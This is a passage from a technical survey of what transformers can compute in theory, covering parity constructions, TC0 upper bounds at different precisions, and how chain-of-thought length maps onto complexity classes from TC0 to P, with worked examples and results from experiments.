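Neither impossibility argument applies to such a head. Fixing a few bits does not capture its attention, because every tied position keeps its share. The head also no longer copies an existing vector, the step that kept the circuit small. Hao and colleagues point out that averages over arbitrary sets of positions can take exponentially many values, too many to describe with a number of bits proportional to log n. The share of 1s takes only n + 1 values, but a circuit would still have to count the 1s to find it, and AC0 circuits cannot do that.

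Barceló and colleagues proved that averaging hard attention can also compute parity. It can answer any yes-or-no question about a bit string's length and number of 1s, such as whether the number of 1s is prime. The construction relies heavily on the position encoding, which can contain the answer for every possible count.

### Parity with softmax attention

Hahn proved only a weaker result for softmax attention. He explained that proving a limit as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem. For example, a proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas would separate TC0 from NC1.

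Hahn proves that changing one token in an input of length n changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant times 1/n. In a given transformer with bounded position encodings, the attention scores are also bounded, so no position can receive more than about a constant times 1/n of the attention. A fixed number of layers can amplify the effect of the change by at most a constant factor. Flipping one bit always flips the parity but barely changes the output on a long input, so the model must give almost the same probability to "odd" whether or not it is true. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) explains that Hahn's result rules out transformers that decide parity with a fixed margin, provided that their internal functions have no sudden jumps.

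A model can always be right even when its confidence is low. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives hand-set weights for a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at every length. Its position encoding contains i/n and (−1)ⁱ, where i is the position and n is the input length, including an extra token for the answer at position 0. For the string 01101, which has three 1s, n is therefore 6.

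1. **Count.** A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions and returns the share of 1s, 3/6.
2. **Mark the count as a position.** At each position, the feed-forward step compares this share with i/n. It writes 1/n at position 3 and zero everywhere else.
3. **Check whether that position is odd.** In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The difference between their results is positive if the mark is on an odd position and negative if it is on an even one.

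For even n, the size of the difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads concentrate attention on their positions. With c = 1, the difference in the example is 0.042, and the model assigns "odd" a probability of 0.511. For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of 1s, that probability is about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak's implementation was right on all the strings they tested, with lengths up to 1,000.

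Layer normalisation can also make the model confident, because it divides a vector by its spread and so can enlarge even a tiny difference to a fixed size. But practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the confidence shrink again as the input grows.

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to learn parity, a problem that later work explains. They did find that trained models do worse on simpler tasks because attention spreads thinner over longer inputs. A transformer trained on 10-bit strings to report whether the first bit was 1 did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this. In English–Vietnamese translation, the same change raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 for models trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

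One unrealistic feature of the construction is its position encoding, i/n, which depends on the input length n. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removed this dependence using three layers, but every position still had to attend to the whole input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gave a four-layer softmax construction that works with or without masking, needs no layer normalisation, and uses a position encoding that does not depend on n.

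They also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs of a given length. On three bits, majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5 and parity has 3. In a single layer, each bit adds its own term to the numerator and denominator of the attention average, so the output depends on a fixed number of ratios of linear functions of the bits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that this limits the layer's average sensitivity to about √n, up to powers of log n, while parity has an average sensitivity of n.

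## The TC0 ceiling for transformers that answer at once, 2021 to 2025

An attention head that averages over many positions can count, and counting takes a transformer beyond AC0. Starting in 2021, a series of proofs showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class that adds majority gates to AC0 circuits. This holds for both softmax attention and hard attention that averages over ties, as long as the numbers inside the model have a realistic number of bits.

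### Numbers that hold too much

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) proved the first TC0 upper bound in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. They call hard attention "saturated" when it averages over ties. The AC0 limit for unique hard attention holds whatever kind of numbers and internal functions the transformer uses, but with averaging, a limit exists only if both are restricted.

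An extreme case shows why. Suppose the transformer works with exact fractions, and its embedding and feed-forward steps may be any functions whose output is at most a constant factor longer than their input. One layer with one head can then recognise every language, including undecidable ones. The embedding gives position i the value 1/pᵢ if its bit is 1, where pᵢ is the ith prime number, and 0 otherwise. In the string 01101, the 1s are at positions 2, 3 and 5, and the corresponding primes are 3, 5 and 11. Up to a factor of n, the head returns

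1/3 + 1/5 + 1/11 = 103/165

Because 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the denominator identifies every position that holds a 1. The feed-forward step receives the whole input as a single number and may apply any function to it.

Merrill and colleagues consider this construction unrealistic and switch to floating-point numbers, which they define as fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. Such fractions stay short when a head adds them up. For example, in 3/4 + 5/8 + 1/2 = 15/8, the denominator of the sum is the largest of the three. Adding n of them lengthens the result by only about log n bits, so every number in the transformer has a length proportional to log n, and no single vector can hold a long input. A TC0 circuit can then simulate each head by finding the highest score, adding up the tied values and dividing by their count.

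They also trained one-layer transformers on majority, using strings that averaged about 50 bits, and tested them on strings up to five times as long. The models without position encodings generalised best, which fits a construction that only has to count.

The proof did not cover softmax, because the exponential of a number can take far more bits than the number itself. It also left open whether the circuits could be uniform.

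### A softmax layer as a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, settled both points by assuming log precision throughout. Every vector inside the model has at most c log n bits for some constant c, and the model rounds exponentials to fit. With wᵢⱼ for the exponential of the score between positions i and j, a head computes

(wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₙ

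The circuit for one layer has five stages:

1. **Weights.** The score is a product of two short vectors, and the weight is its exponential. Because the two vectors together have only about 2c log n bits, a lookup table can go straight from the vectors to the rounded weight. As in the proof of Hao and colleagues, such a table needs three levels of gates and polynomial size. Separate copies handle all n² pairs of positions at once.
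2. **Normaliser.** The circuit adds n weights to get Zᵢ.
3. **Shares.** Each term wᵢⱼvⱼ/Zᵢ depends on three short inputs, so another table supplies it.
4. **Average.** The circuit adds the n shares.
5. **Feed-forward step.** This step, including residual connections and layer normalisation, is a function of a few short vectors at one position. A table is again enough.

Only the two additions need majority gates. A table for them would need an entry for every possible list of n numbers, and the number of such lists is exponential in n.

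Majority gates can add 5 + 3 + 6, or 101 + 011 + 110 in binary, by counting. The circuit uses 21 gates with 21 input wires each. Each bit worth 4 connects to every gate four times, each bit worth 2 twice, and each bit worth 1 once, so 14 of a gate's wires carry a 1. The kth gate outputs 1 if at least k of its wires carry a 1, so the first 14 gates output 1 and the rest output 0. A few levels of AND and OR gates can then turn this pattern into 1110, which is 14 in binary. A number with c log n bits needs at most nᶜ wires per gate, so the circuit's size stays polynomial in n. Floating-point numbers with very different exponents take more work. The circuit shifts them to a common scale, which turns them into integers with polynomially many bits, and then adds these with a classical constant-depth method for long integers.

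If the addition circuit has depth a, a layer has depth 9 + 2a. Reading in the tokens and positions takes three more levels, so L layers have total depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. For a model with 100 layers, the total depth is 903 + 200a at every input length.

The circuit is useful for classifying the transformer, but it is too large to be practical to build. With 1,024 tokens and 20-bit vectors, the table for a single pair of positions has 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion, and each head has about a million pairs.

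The circuits are also uniform, meaning that a machine with logarithmic memory can print them. The machine only has to keep track of the current layer, position and gate. It pads all tables of the same kind to the same size, so it can calculate where each wire goes. Strobl proved uniformity for averaging hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023).

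Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, then reached the stricter DLOGTIME-uniformity. They divide the circuit into blocks, one for each operation in the transformer, and give every block the same power-of-two size, so that the leading bits of a gate's number identify its block. With blocks of 1,024 gates, for example, gate 5,000 is gate 904 of block 4, counting from zero.

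Uniformity allows a comparison between transformers and ordinary computers. L contains uniform TC0, so a sequential machine with logarithmic memory can compute anything that a log-precision transformer can compute in one pass.

### One sentence for every length

Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 consists of exactly the languages that a sentence of first-order logic with majority can describe. So for every log-precision transformer, there is a single sentence of this logic, the same for all input lengths, that is true of exactly the strings the transformer accepts.

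The variables in such a sentence stand for positions. Its basic statements are "position i holds the symbol a", written a(i), comparisons such as i < j, and "the jth binary digit of i is 1". The sentence may combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and it may use three quantifiers:

- ∃i φ means that φ holds for some position i;
- ∀i φ means that φ holds for every position i;
- Mi φ means that φ holds for at least half of the positions i.

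For example, this sentence describes the strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's:

Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

At least half of the positions must hold an a, at least half must hold a b, and no b may come before an a. The string aaaabbbb meets all three conditions. The string aaabbbbb fails because it has too few a's. The string baaaabbb has enough of each letter but fails because it has a b before an a.

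The translation goes only from transformers to logic. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic have no equivalent transformer, and they suspect that two levels of nested quantifiers are enough to describe any transformer.

Integer division is complete for TC0, so running a log-precision transformer on any input can be reduced to a single division. Simple formulas can define two whole numbers from the transformer and its input, and one particular binary digit of their quotient is the transformer's answer.

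### Fewer bits, and rounding along the way

Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, but theorems about constant precision concern inputs so long that evenly spread attention weights round to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that this takes more than about 67 million tokens in float16, but only about 2,000 in an 8-bit format.

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* shows that constant-precision transformers can be expressed in a counting logic that cannot describe the set of strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s. But Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained transformers have learned a harder version of this task, with three symbols. Log precision is the better model at the input lengths those transformers handled.

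Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, object to a different assumption in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, whose proof adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. In practice, they argue, rounding happens after every addition. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, has no number between 256 and 258. If a head adds a thousand 1s in this format and rounds each time, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the total stays there. With one rounding at the end, the result is 1,000. In a 32-bit format, the total stops growing at about 16.8 million.

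Transformers that use a constant number of bits and round after every addition stay inside AC0. The running total can take only finitely many values, so repeated addition works like a finite automaton whose state is that total. Adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order, even after rounding, so if adding a number raises the total, adding it again can't lower it. This rules out cycles such as the alternation between odd and even that parity requires. Automata without such cycles recognise only star-free languages, all of which are in AC0.

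With log precision, the number of possible totals grows with n, so this argument no longer works. Li and colleagues show by a different proof that TC0 is still an upper bound for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the binary point. They leave open whether the bound also holds for floating-point numbers when the model rounds after every addition.

Li and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds for transformers whose vectors may grow polynomially with input length. These transformers compute exactly the functions in AC0 with constant precision and exactly those in TC0 with logarithmic precision. The TC0 result is plausible because a vector that long can hold the whole input, and a feed-forward unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can act as a majority gate. Both classes are non-uniform here because Li and colleagues allow a different transformer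 for each input length.

### More bits do not raise the ceiling

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that transformers remain within TC0 even with vastly higher numerical precision.

For averaging hard attention without layer normalisation, Chiang's proof needs no rounding. If the weights are fractions, so are all the numbers inside the model. The common denominator of n fractions may be the product of all their denominators, so each layer can multiply the number of bits by about n. After L layers, the numbers can have on the order of nᴸ times as many bits as the position encodings, which is still polynomial because L is fixed. The construction with prime numbers does not contradict this result because its feed-forward step could be any function, while Chiang's is an ordinary network with fixed weights.

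Lookup tables are useless for numbers this long, so the circuit has to do real arithmetic. Hesse, Allender and Barrington had shown in 2002 that TC0 circuits can multiply n long numbers together and can divide. Softmax also needs exponentials, which Chiang computes with a power series. To find exp(5), for example, the circuit first subtracts as many multiples of ln 2 ≈ 0.6931 as fit. Seven do, and they leave r ≈ 0.1480. The series

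exp(r) = 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + r⁴/24 + …

gives 1.15948 after five terms. Multiplying by 2⁷ gives 148.413, which matches exp(5) to three decimal places. For p bits of accuracy the circuit needs a number of terms proportional to p, and it can compute all of them at the same time. TC0 therefore contains every problem that a softmax transformer can solve with polynomially many bits per number.

Chiang's last result covers softmax transformers that compute with exact real numbers and output a positive number for "yes" and a negative number for "no". If the output on inputs of length n is always at least 2^(−nᵏ) away from zero, for some fixed k, then the problem is in TC0, because a circuit can approximate the output closely enough to get its sign right. The parity transformer of Chiang and Cholak meets this condition, since its output's distance from zero shrinks only like 1/n². An exact softmax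 transformer could exceed TC0 only if its answer sometimes depended on differences smaller than 2^(−nᵏ) for every fixed k, which no real computer could detect on long inputs.

The results for different precisions and widths are as follows:

| Bits per number | Vector length | What one pass can solve | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Polynomial in n | Exactly AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Proportional to log n | Polynomial in n | Exactly TC0 | Li and colleagues |
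| Constant, or proportional to log n | Proportional to log n | Strictly less than with polynomial length | Li and colleagues |
| Proportional to log n | Constant | Only problems in uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Constant | Only problems in uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| Unlimited, with averaging hard attention and no layer normalisation | Constant | Only problems in uniform TC0 | Chiang |

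In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still gave AC0 as the upper bound for constant precision and TC0 for log precision, and called both essentially tight if the vectors may be polynomially long. Real models have vectors of fixed length, so they may well be less powerful than TC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that adding blank padding tokens can bring them up to TC0.

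### Problems above the ceiling

Because the S5 word problem is NC1-complete, no fixed transformer solves it at every length in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1, which most researchers consider unlikely. The same reasoning applies to complete problems for larger classes:

| Problem | Complete for | No fixed transformer solves it in one pass unless |
|---|---|---|
| Combining rearrangements of five objects; deciding whether a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
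| Deciding whether a path joins two points of an undirected graph | L | TC0 = L |
| Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way arrows | NL | TC0 = NL |
| Evaluating an arbitrary circuit; deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | P | TC0 = P |
| Deciding whether some choice of inputs makes a formula true | NP | TC0 = NP |

The assumptions become safer further down the table, because if TC0 equalled P, it would also equal NC1, L and NL, which lie in between. The case that a transformer cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits in one pass is therefore at least as strong as the case that it cannot solve the S5 word problem in one pass.

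Chiang uses Boolean formulas to show how close the limit of what transformers can compute is to tasks they can do. Checking that a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is well formed is essentially bracket matching, which transformers can do with either averaging hard attention or softmax attention. But determining whether such a formula is true is an NC1-complete problem.

Solving systems of linear equations is in NC, as is computing determinants, so Merrill and Sabharwal go too far when they also list it as P-complete. But Feng and colleagues observed in 2023 that solving linear equations modulo a prime is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, so log-precision transformers can't solve such systems of every size in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1.

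At least one limit on log-precision transformers that answer at once does not depend on an unproven conjecture. They cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Allender proved in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* places these transformers in that class. The earlier bound, which only required that a machine could print the circuits in logarithmic memory, was too loose for Allender's theorem to apply.

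Transformers can evaluate circuits if the circuits' depth is limited. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that reads a description of any majority circuit of depth d, together with the circuit's input, and computes the output. Every two layers evaluate one level of the circuit. In the first, each token that represents a wire fetches the value of the gate the wire comes from. In the second, each gate averages over its own wires and compares the share of 1s with its threshold. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore carry out any TC0 computation that its input spells out as a circuit, though it may not be able to solve the same problem without being given the circuit.

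### What happens at a given length

If TC0 differs from NC1, every fixed model gives wrong answers to the S5 word problem at infinitely many lengths. If a model erred at only finitely many lengths, a TC0 circuit family could store the corrections and solve the problem. But the first error might come at length 50 or 50 trillion, and it might affect only one input of that length. A 40-layer model that combined rearrangements in pairs at each layer would have enough depth for a sequence of about a trillion.

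The limit on the number of bits is equally flexible, since any actual model stays within c log n bits at any given input length n if c is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that their theorem does not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems on fairly short inputs.

This also weakens an experiment they propose. If a trained transformer generalised perfectly to harder instances of a problem than those it was trained on, they would take this as a hint that the problem is in TC0. But a 40-layer model that had learned to combine rearrangements in pairs would pass any feasible test of this kind, even if TC0 and NC1 differ.

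The theorem also assumes that the model answers in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof no longer works once a decoder reads back its own output.

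## Chain of thought: how many steps reach which class, 2023 to 2026

When a decoder reads back its own output, each pass through its layers is still a TC0 computation, but it can build on the results of earlier passes. A 40-layer model that writes 500 tokens before its answer can therefore run about 20,000 layers in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the model's effective depth. The TC0 theorem covers a fixed number of passes, while the Turing machine simulations of 2019 to 2021 allow an unlimited number, so the two results are compatible. A real reasoning model falls between these cases because it writes more tokens for longer inputs, but not without limit.

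Only the chosen token gets from the top layer back to the bottom one, so the model has to split its work into small pieces. Quanta Magazine compares this to adding two 20-digit numbers column by column on paper. Feng and colleagues study arithmetic modulo a prime, where every number is a single token. Modulo 11, for example, a model can write

3 × (5 + 4) − 2 = 3 × 9 − 2 = 5 − 2 = 3

A transformer can evaluate an expression by rewriting it repeatedly, performing one operation each time and copying the rest. Five layers with five heads each are enough to do this for expressions of any length. The vectors keep a fixed size, although the weights may grow with the maximum length. Without these intermediate steps, no fixed log-precision transformer can evaluate expressions of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. For systems of linear equations, four layers are enough if the model writes out the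 solution step by step, eliminating one variable at a time.

Feng and colleagues also cover dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems. Edit distance, for example, is the minimum total weight of the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Each cell of the table holds the edit distance between a prefix of one string and a prefix of the other, and depends on three neighbouring cells and two letters. For two strings of 20 letters, the table has 441 cells. A transformer of fixed depth can write such a table cell by cell if each cell depends on a fixed number of earlier cells and input symbols and the rules for filling it in are simple enough. The same method can decide whether a given grammar generates a given string, which is a P-complete problem.

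### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the power of a log-precision decoder depends on the number of tokens it may write. Together with a result by Li and colleagues, their answer is as follows:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can do | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
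| None | Solve some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | No example of a gain | TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Recognise every regular language, run every linear-time Turing machine | Roughly quadratic time and linear memory |
| Proportional to n² | Decide whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way arrows | Roughly n⁴ time and quadratic memory |
| Any polynomial in n | Solve every problem in P | P |

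A logarithmic chain is too short to add much computational power. For an input of 1,000 tokens it has about 10 tokens, and if each is 0 or 1, only 1,024 chains are possible. Li and colleagues use this to turn the whole process into a shallow circuit with a separate branch for every possible chain. All branches check in parallel whether the model would have generated their tokens, and the circuit takes its answer from the only branch that passes. With a larger vocabulary the number of branches is still polynomial in n. Logarithmic chains therefore stay within TC0 at log precision and within AC0 at constant precision. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that they stay within L, and thought such chains might solve L-complete problems. The enumeration argument rules this out unless TC0 equals L.

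A chain of linear length has too many possibilities to enumerate, and it is long enough to run any finite automaton. For the S5 word problem, the model writes the result so far after each rearrangement. In the running example, the result after four rearrangements is 42513. To write the next token, the model fetches the fifth rearrangement, 23451, and a feed-forward layer looks up the combination, 53124. After eight such steps, the model reaches 24315. A linear number of tokens is therefore enough to solve an NC1-complete problem.

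For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of tokens to the time and memory of a Turing machine. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer solves by writing about t tokens, where t may depend on n. TIME(t) and SPACE(t) are the problems that a Turing machine solves in time or memory proportional to t. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to powers of log n

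The first inclusion holds because a transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine per token. To meet the memory bound, a machine simulating the transformer stores only the t generated tokens and recomputes everything else. Each pass is in TC0, and therefore in L, so the recomputation takes only logarithmic memory. To meet the time bound, the machine runs n + t passes and in each one compares the current position with at most n + t others.

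If t is a polynomial, the first and last inclusions together give exactly P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably impractical.

If t is linear, the memory bound places these transformers within the context-sensitive languages, the level of the Chomsky hierarchy above the context-free ones. They cannot recognise all context-free languages unless these can be parsed in roughly quadratic time, and the best known parsing algorithms take as long as multiplying two matrices. The gap between the bounds will be hard to close, because improving the lower bound or the memory bound by much more than a factor of log t would settle long-standing questions about Turing machines.

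### The layer-norm hash

To run an automaton or a Turing machine, attention has to find the earlier token with a particular number, such as the fifth input or the last visit to cell 2 of the tape. The model receives these numbers as fractions with different denominators, as in the proof of Pérez and colleagues. In the machine that adds one, for example, cell 2 appears as 2/4 at step 4 and as 2/6 at step 6.

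To compare them without special position encodings or a non-standard attention score, Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its length. At step i, with the head on cell x, the model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i). Its mean is zero, and dividing by its length cancels i:

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

This is the layer-norm hash of x. It is the same four numbers at every step, so cell 2 always gives about (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32). The ordinary dot product of two hashes is

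φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

The score is 1 if q = k and smaller otherwise. For q = 2, cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0.447, 0.949, 1 and 0.990, so hard attention selects the visits to cell 2.

High cell numbers are harder to tell apart. The score for cells i and i − 1 falls short of 1 by at least 1/(2i⁴), which a number with about 4 log i bits can still represent. Log precision is therefore enough. If the head has visited the right cell several times, the model needs the latest visit, so it subtracts a small penalty that shrinks from one position to the next. The penalty must stay below 1/(2i⁴), or a recent visit to a neighbouring cell could win. Merrill and Sabharwal build it from the fractions 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3), whose repeated differences give

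6 / (i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3))

One hundredth of this is small enough once i is at least 5.

The automaton uses the same hash to fetch its next input. To read the fifth rearrangement, the model attends equally to a marker at the start of the input and to the four states it wrote before the current one, so the marker receives 1/5 of the attention. The fifth input position has computed 1/5 in a similar way, so the two hashes match. The construction needs no position encoding.

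It still differs from real models. It uses hard attention that averages over ties, and for Turing machines it doesn't let a position attend to itself. It also applies layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector, while a standard layer normalises the whole vector.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues work with circuits rather than Turing machines, and prove that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. Two layers, a constant number of bits per number, and vectors of length proportional to log n are enough.

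Seven gates can compute the parity of two bits. On the input 10, which contains an odd number of 1s, the model writes the following tokens:

| Position | Gate | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bit 1 AND bit 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT gate 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | NOT bit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | NOT bit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Gate 5 AND gate 6 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 8 | NOT gate 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Gate 4 AND gate 8 | 1, 1 | 1 |

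The wiring of the circuit is stored in the position encodings. To write token 7, the model works at position 6, whose encoding contains its own number, the type of the next gate (AND) and the numbers of that gate's inputs (5 and 6). The first layer fetches the value at position 5 and the second layer the value at position 6. With a and b for these values, and c = 1 for AND or c = 0 for NOT, the feed-forward step computes

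ReLU(1 − a − c) + ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

Here a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, so the result is 0. Each vector contains 3k + 6 numbers, where k is the number of bits in a gate number. For a circuit with a million gates and inputs in total, k is 20, so each vector contains 66.

Softmax attention normally gives every position some weight, but the rounding in this model lets it put all the weight on the right gate. The attention score compares two gate numbers bit by bit. Matching bits leave the running total at 0, while a single mismatch drives it to the most negative number the format can hold. The exponential of that number rounds to zero, so gates with the wrong number get no weight.

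The chain has one token per gate, however shallow the circuit is. Gates 3, 5 and 6 could be evaluated in parallel, but the model writes them one after another. For the parity of 1,000 bits, repeating the seven-gate block takes 6,993 tokens, although a model that wrote the running parity would need only 1,000. Li and colleagues show that if the model's vectors grow polynomially, it can evaluate a whole TC0 circuit for each token. Repeating the layers inside the model also adds depth, and according to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), it can replace any deterministic chain, using as many iterations as the chain has steps.

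This construction needs a different transformer for each input length because the position encodings contain the circuit. Polynomially long chains then cover all polynomial-size circuit families, including the non-uniform ones that recognise undecidable languages. Merrill and Sabharwal obtain exactly P because their single transformer must handle all input lengths.

### Experiments with and without a chain

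Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, once with step-by-step solutions and once with only the answers. Each training set had a million examples.

| Task | Sizes tested |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 4 to 6 operators |
| Systems of linear equations | 3 to 5 variables |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 50 to 100 numbers |
| Edit distance | Strings averaging 12 to 20 letters |

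With a chain of thought, three-layer models reached near-perfect accuracy on every task and at every problem size. Solving five equations in five variables required a correct chain of about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers, and got worse as the problems grew.

A three-layer model still exceeded 95% accuracy on arithmetic when 30% of its training examples had a missing step and a wrong token. Another model, trained on problems with up to 15 operators, did well on problems with 16 to 18, but these are only slightly longer, and chains of thought often fail on much longer inputs.

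These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the theorem doesn't specify the size at which a model must fail. A model trained on full solutions also gets hundreds of target tokens per example instead of one or a few, so it may do better simply because it has more to learn from.

Li and colleagues controlled for this difference in training data. Besides models with and without a chain, they trained a third group with "hints". These models had to predict the partial result up to each input position but never read these results back. Their training therefore provided much the same information as training with a chain, without the extra depth. Li and colleagues trained all models on fresh random examples, in batches of 64, for up to a million steps.

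One task was composing permutations of five objects. Only the models with a chain of thought did this well; without one, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models with hints also did well on sequences of moderate length, although the chain still helped on long ones.

Iterated squaring repeatedly squares a number modulo p. Starting from 2 with p = 11, the results are 4, 5, 3, 9, 4 and so on. Cryptographers assume that, for suitable large p, no parallel method is much faster than squaring one step at a time. A single-layer model with a chain learned the task, while models without a chain had difficulty. But the experiment used primes below 1,000, so the results start to repeat within 1,000 squarings. A TC0 circuit could count the squarings, find the place in the cycle and look up the answer. The failures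 without a chain are therefore evidence about what the models learned rather than what they could express.

The fourth task, evaluating a random circuit given as a list of gates, is P-complete. The chain contained four tokens for each gate: its type, its two input values and its output. The models with a chain again did better than those with hints, most clearly when they had few layers.

### How short a chain can be

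The constructions show how many tokens are enough, but fewer might also be enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with unique hard attention can't solve some of these problems with many fewer. Parity, for example, requires a number of tokens proportional to the input length.

Their proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes a constant share of the input bits so that each vector inside the model depends on at most c of the remaining bits. Generating a token takes H heads in each of L layers, so fixing at most about cHL more bits determines that token. If cHL were 100, for instance, fixing 100,000 more bits of a million-bit input would determine a chain of 1,000 tokens and its answer, but the parity would still depend on the many bits left free. A model whose chain grows more slowly than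 the input must therefore fail to compute parity on long enough inputs.

The same method gives bounds for other problems, and in each case there is a chain that comes close:

| Problem | Tokens required, up to a constant factor | Tokens that are enough, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Multiplying two N-bit numbers | N, even for the middle digit alone | N log N |
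| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path exists in a directed graph with V points and E arrows | E log V | E log V |

The multiplication chain uses the Fourier transform; the method taught in school would take about N² tokens. A hard-attention model either recognises a regular language without any chain or needs one of linear length. The tokens' content also matters, since no polynomial number of intermediate tokens is enough for parity if every one is the same dot.

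These bounds require no unproved conjecture, and they hold even if the feed-forward steps can compute any function, the vocabulary grows with the input and each input length has its own transformer. But they depend on unique hard attention. Softmax transformers can compute parity without a chain, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn much shorter chains for these problems.

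The experiments used ordinary trained transformers. For parity on strings of up to 500 bits, the models worked when the chain contained every running parity, or only every second or third one, but not when it was much sparser. Skipping parities in this way shortens the chain by a constant factor, which the theory allows. Similarly, a model with three more layers could combine eight rearrangements per token, but its chain would still grow in proportion to the input length.

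Without a chain of thought, small models multiplying binary numbers failed mainly on the middle digits, which are the most sensitive to changes in the input. On directed graphs with 5 to 35 points, models without a chain beat chance only on the smallest graphs, while those with a chain of the required length were always right. Amiri and colleagues also tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini on parity and multiplication, and found that their chains grew at least linearly with the length of the input.

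### Searching a graph

General simulations show that a chain exists for a given problem, but they don't produce a practical one. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) builds small hard-attention decoders for two standard graph algorithms.

Depth-first search follows arrows to new points for as long as it can, then goes back and tries the next branch. The decoder for it has two layers, the first of which determines whether the current point has an unvisited neighbour. The second has one head that finds this neighbour and another that finds the point to return to. The number of steps is proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows. On a tree with n points, the search takes 2(n − 1) steps because it goes along every edge once in each direction.

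Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest distance from one point to every other. Suppose the arrows are A→B with length 4, A→C with length 1, C→B with length 2, C→D with length 8 and B→D with length 5. The decoder again has two layers. The first updates the distances through the current point, and the second moves to the nearest unvisited point:

| Step | Distances updated through | A | B | C | D | Next point |
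|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | C |
| 2 | C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | B |
| 3 | B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | D |

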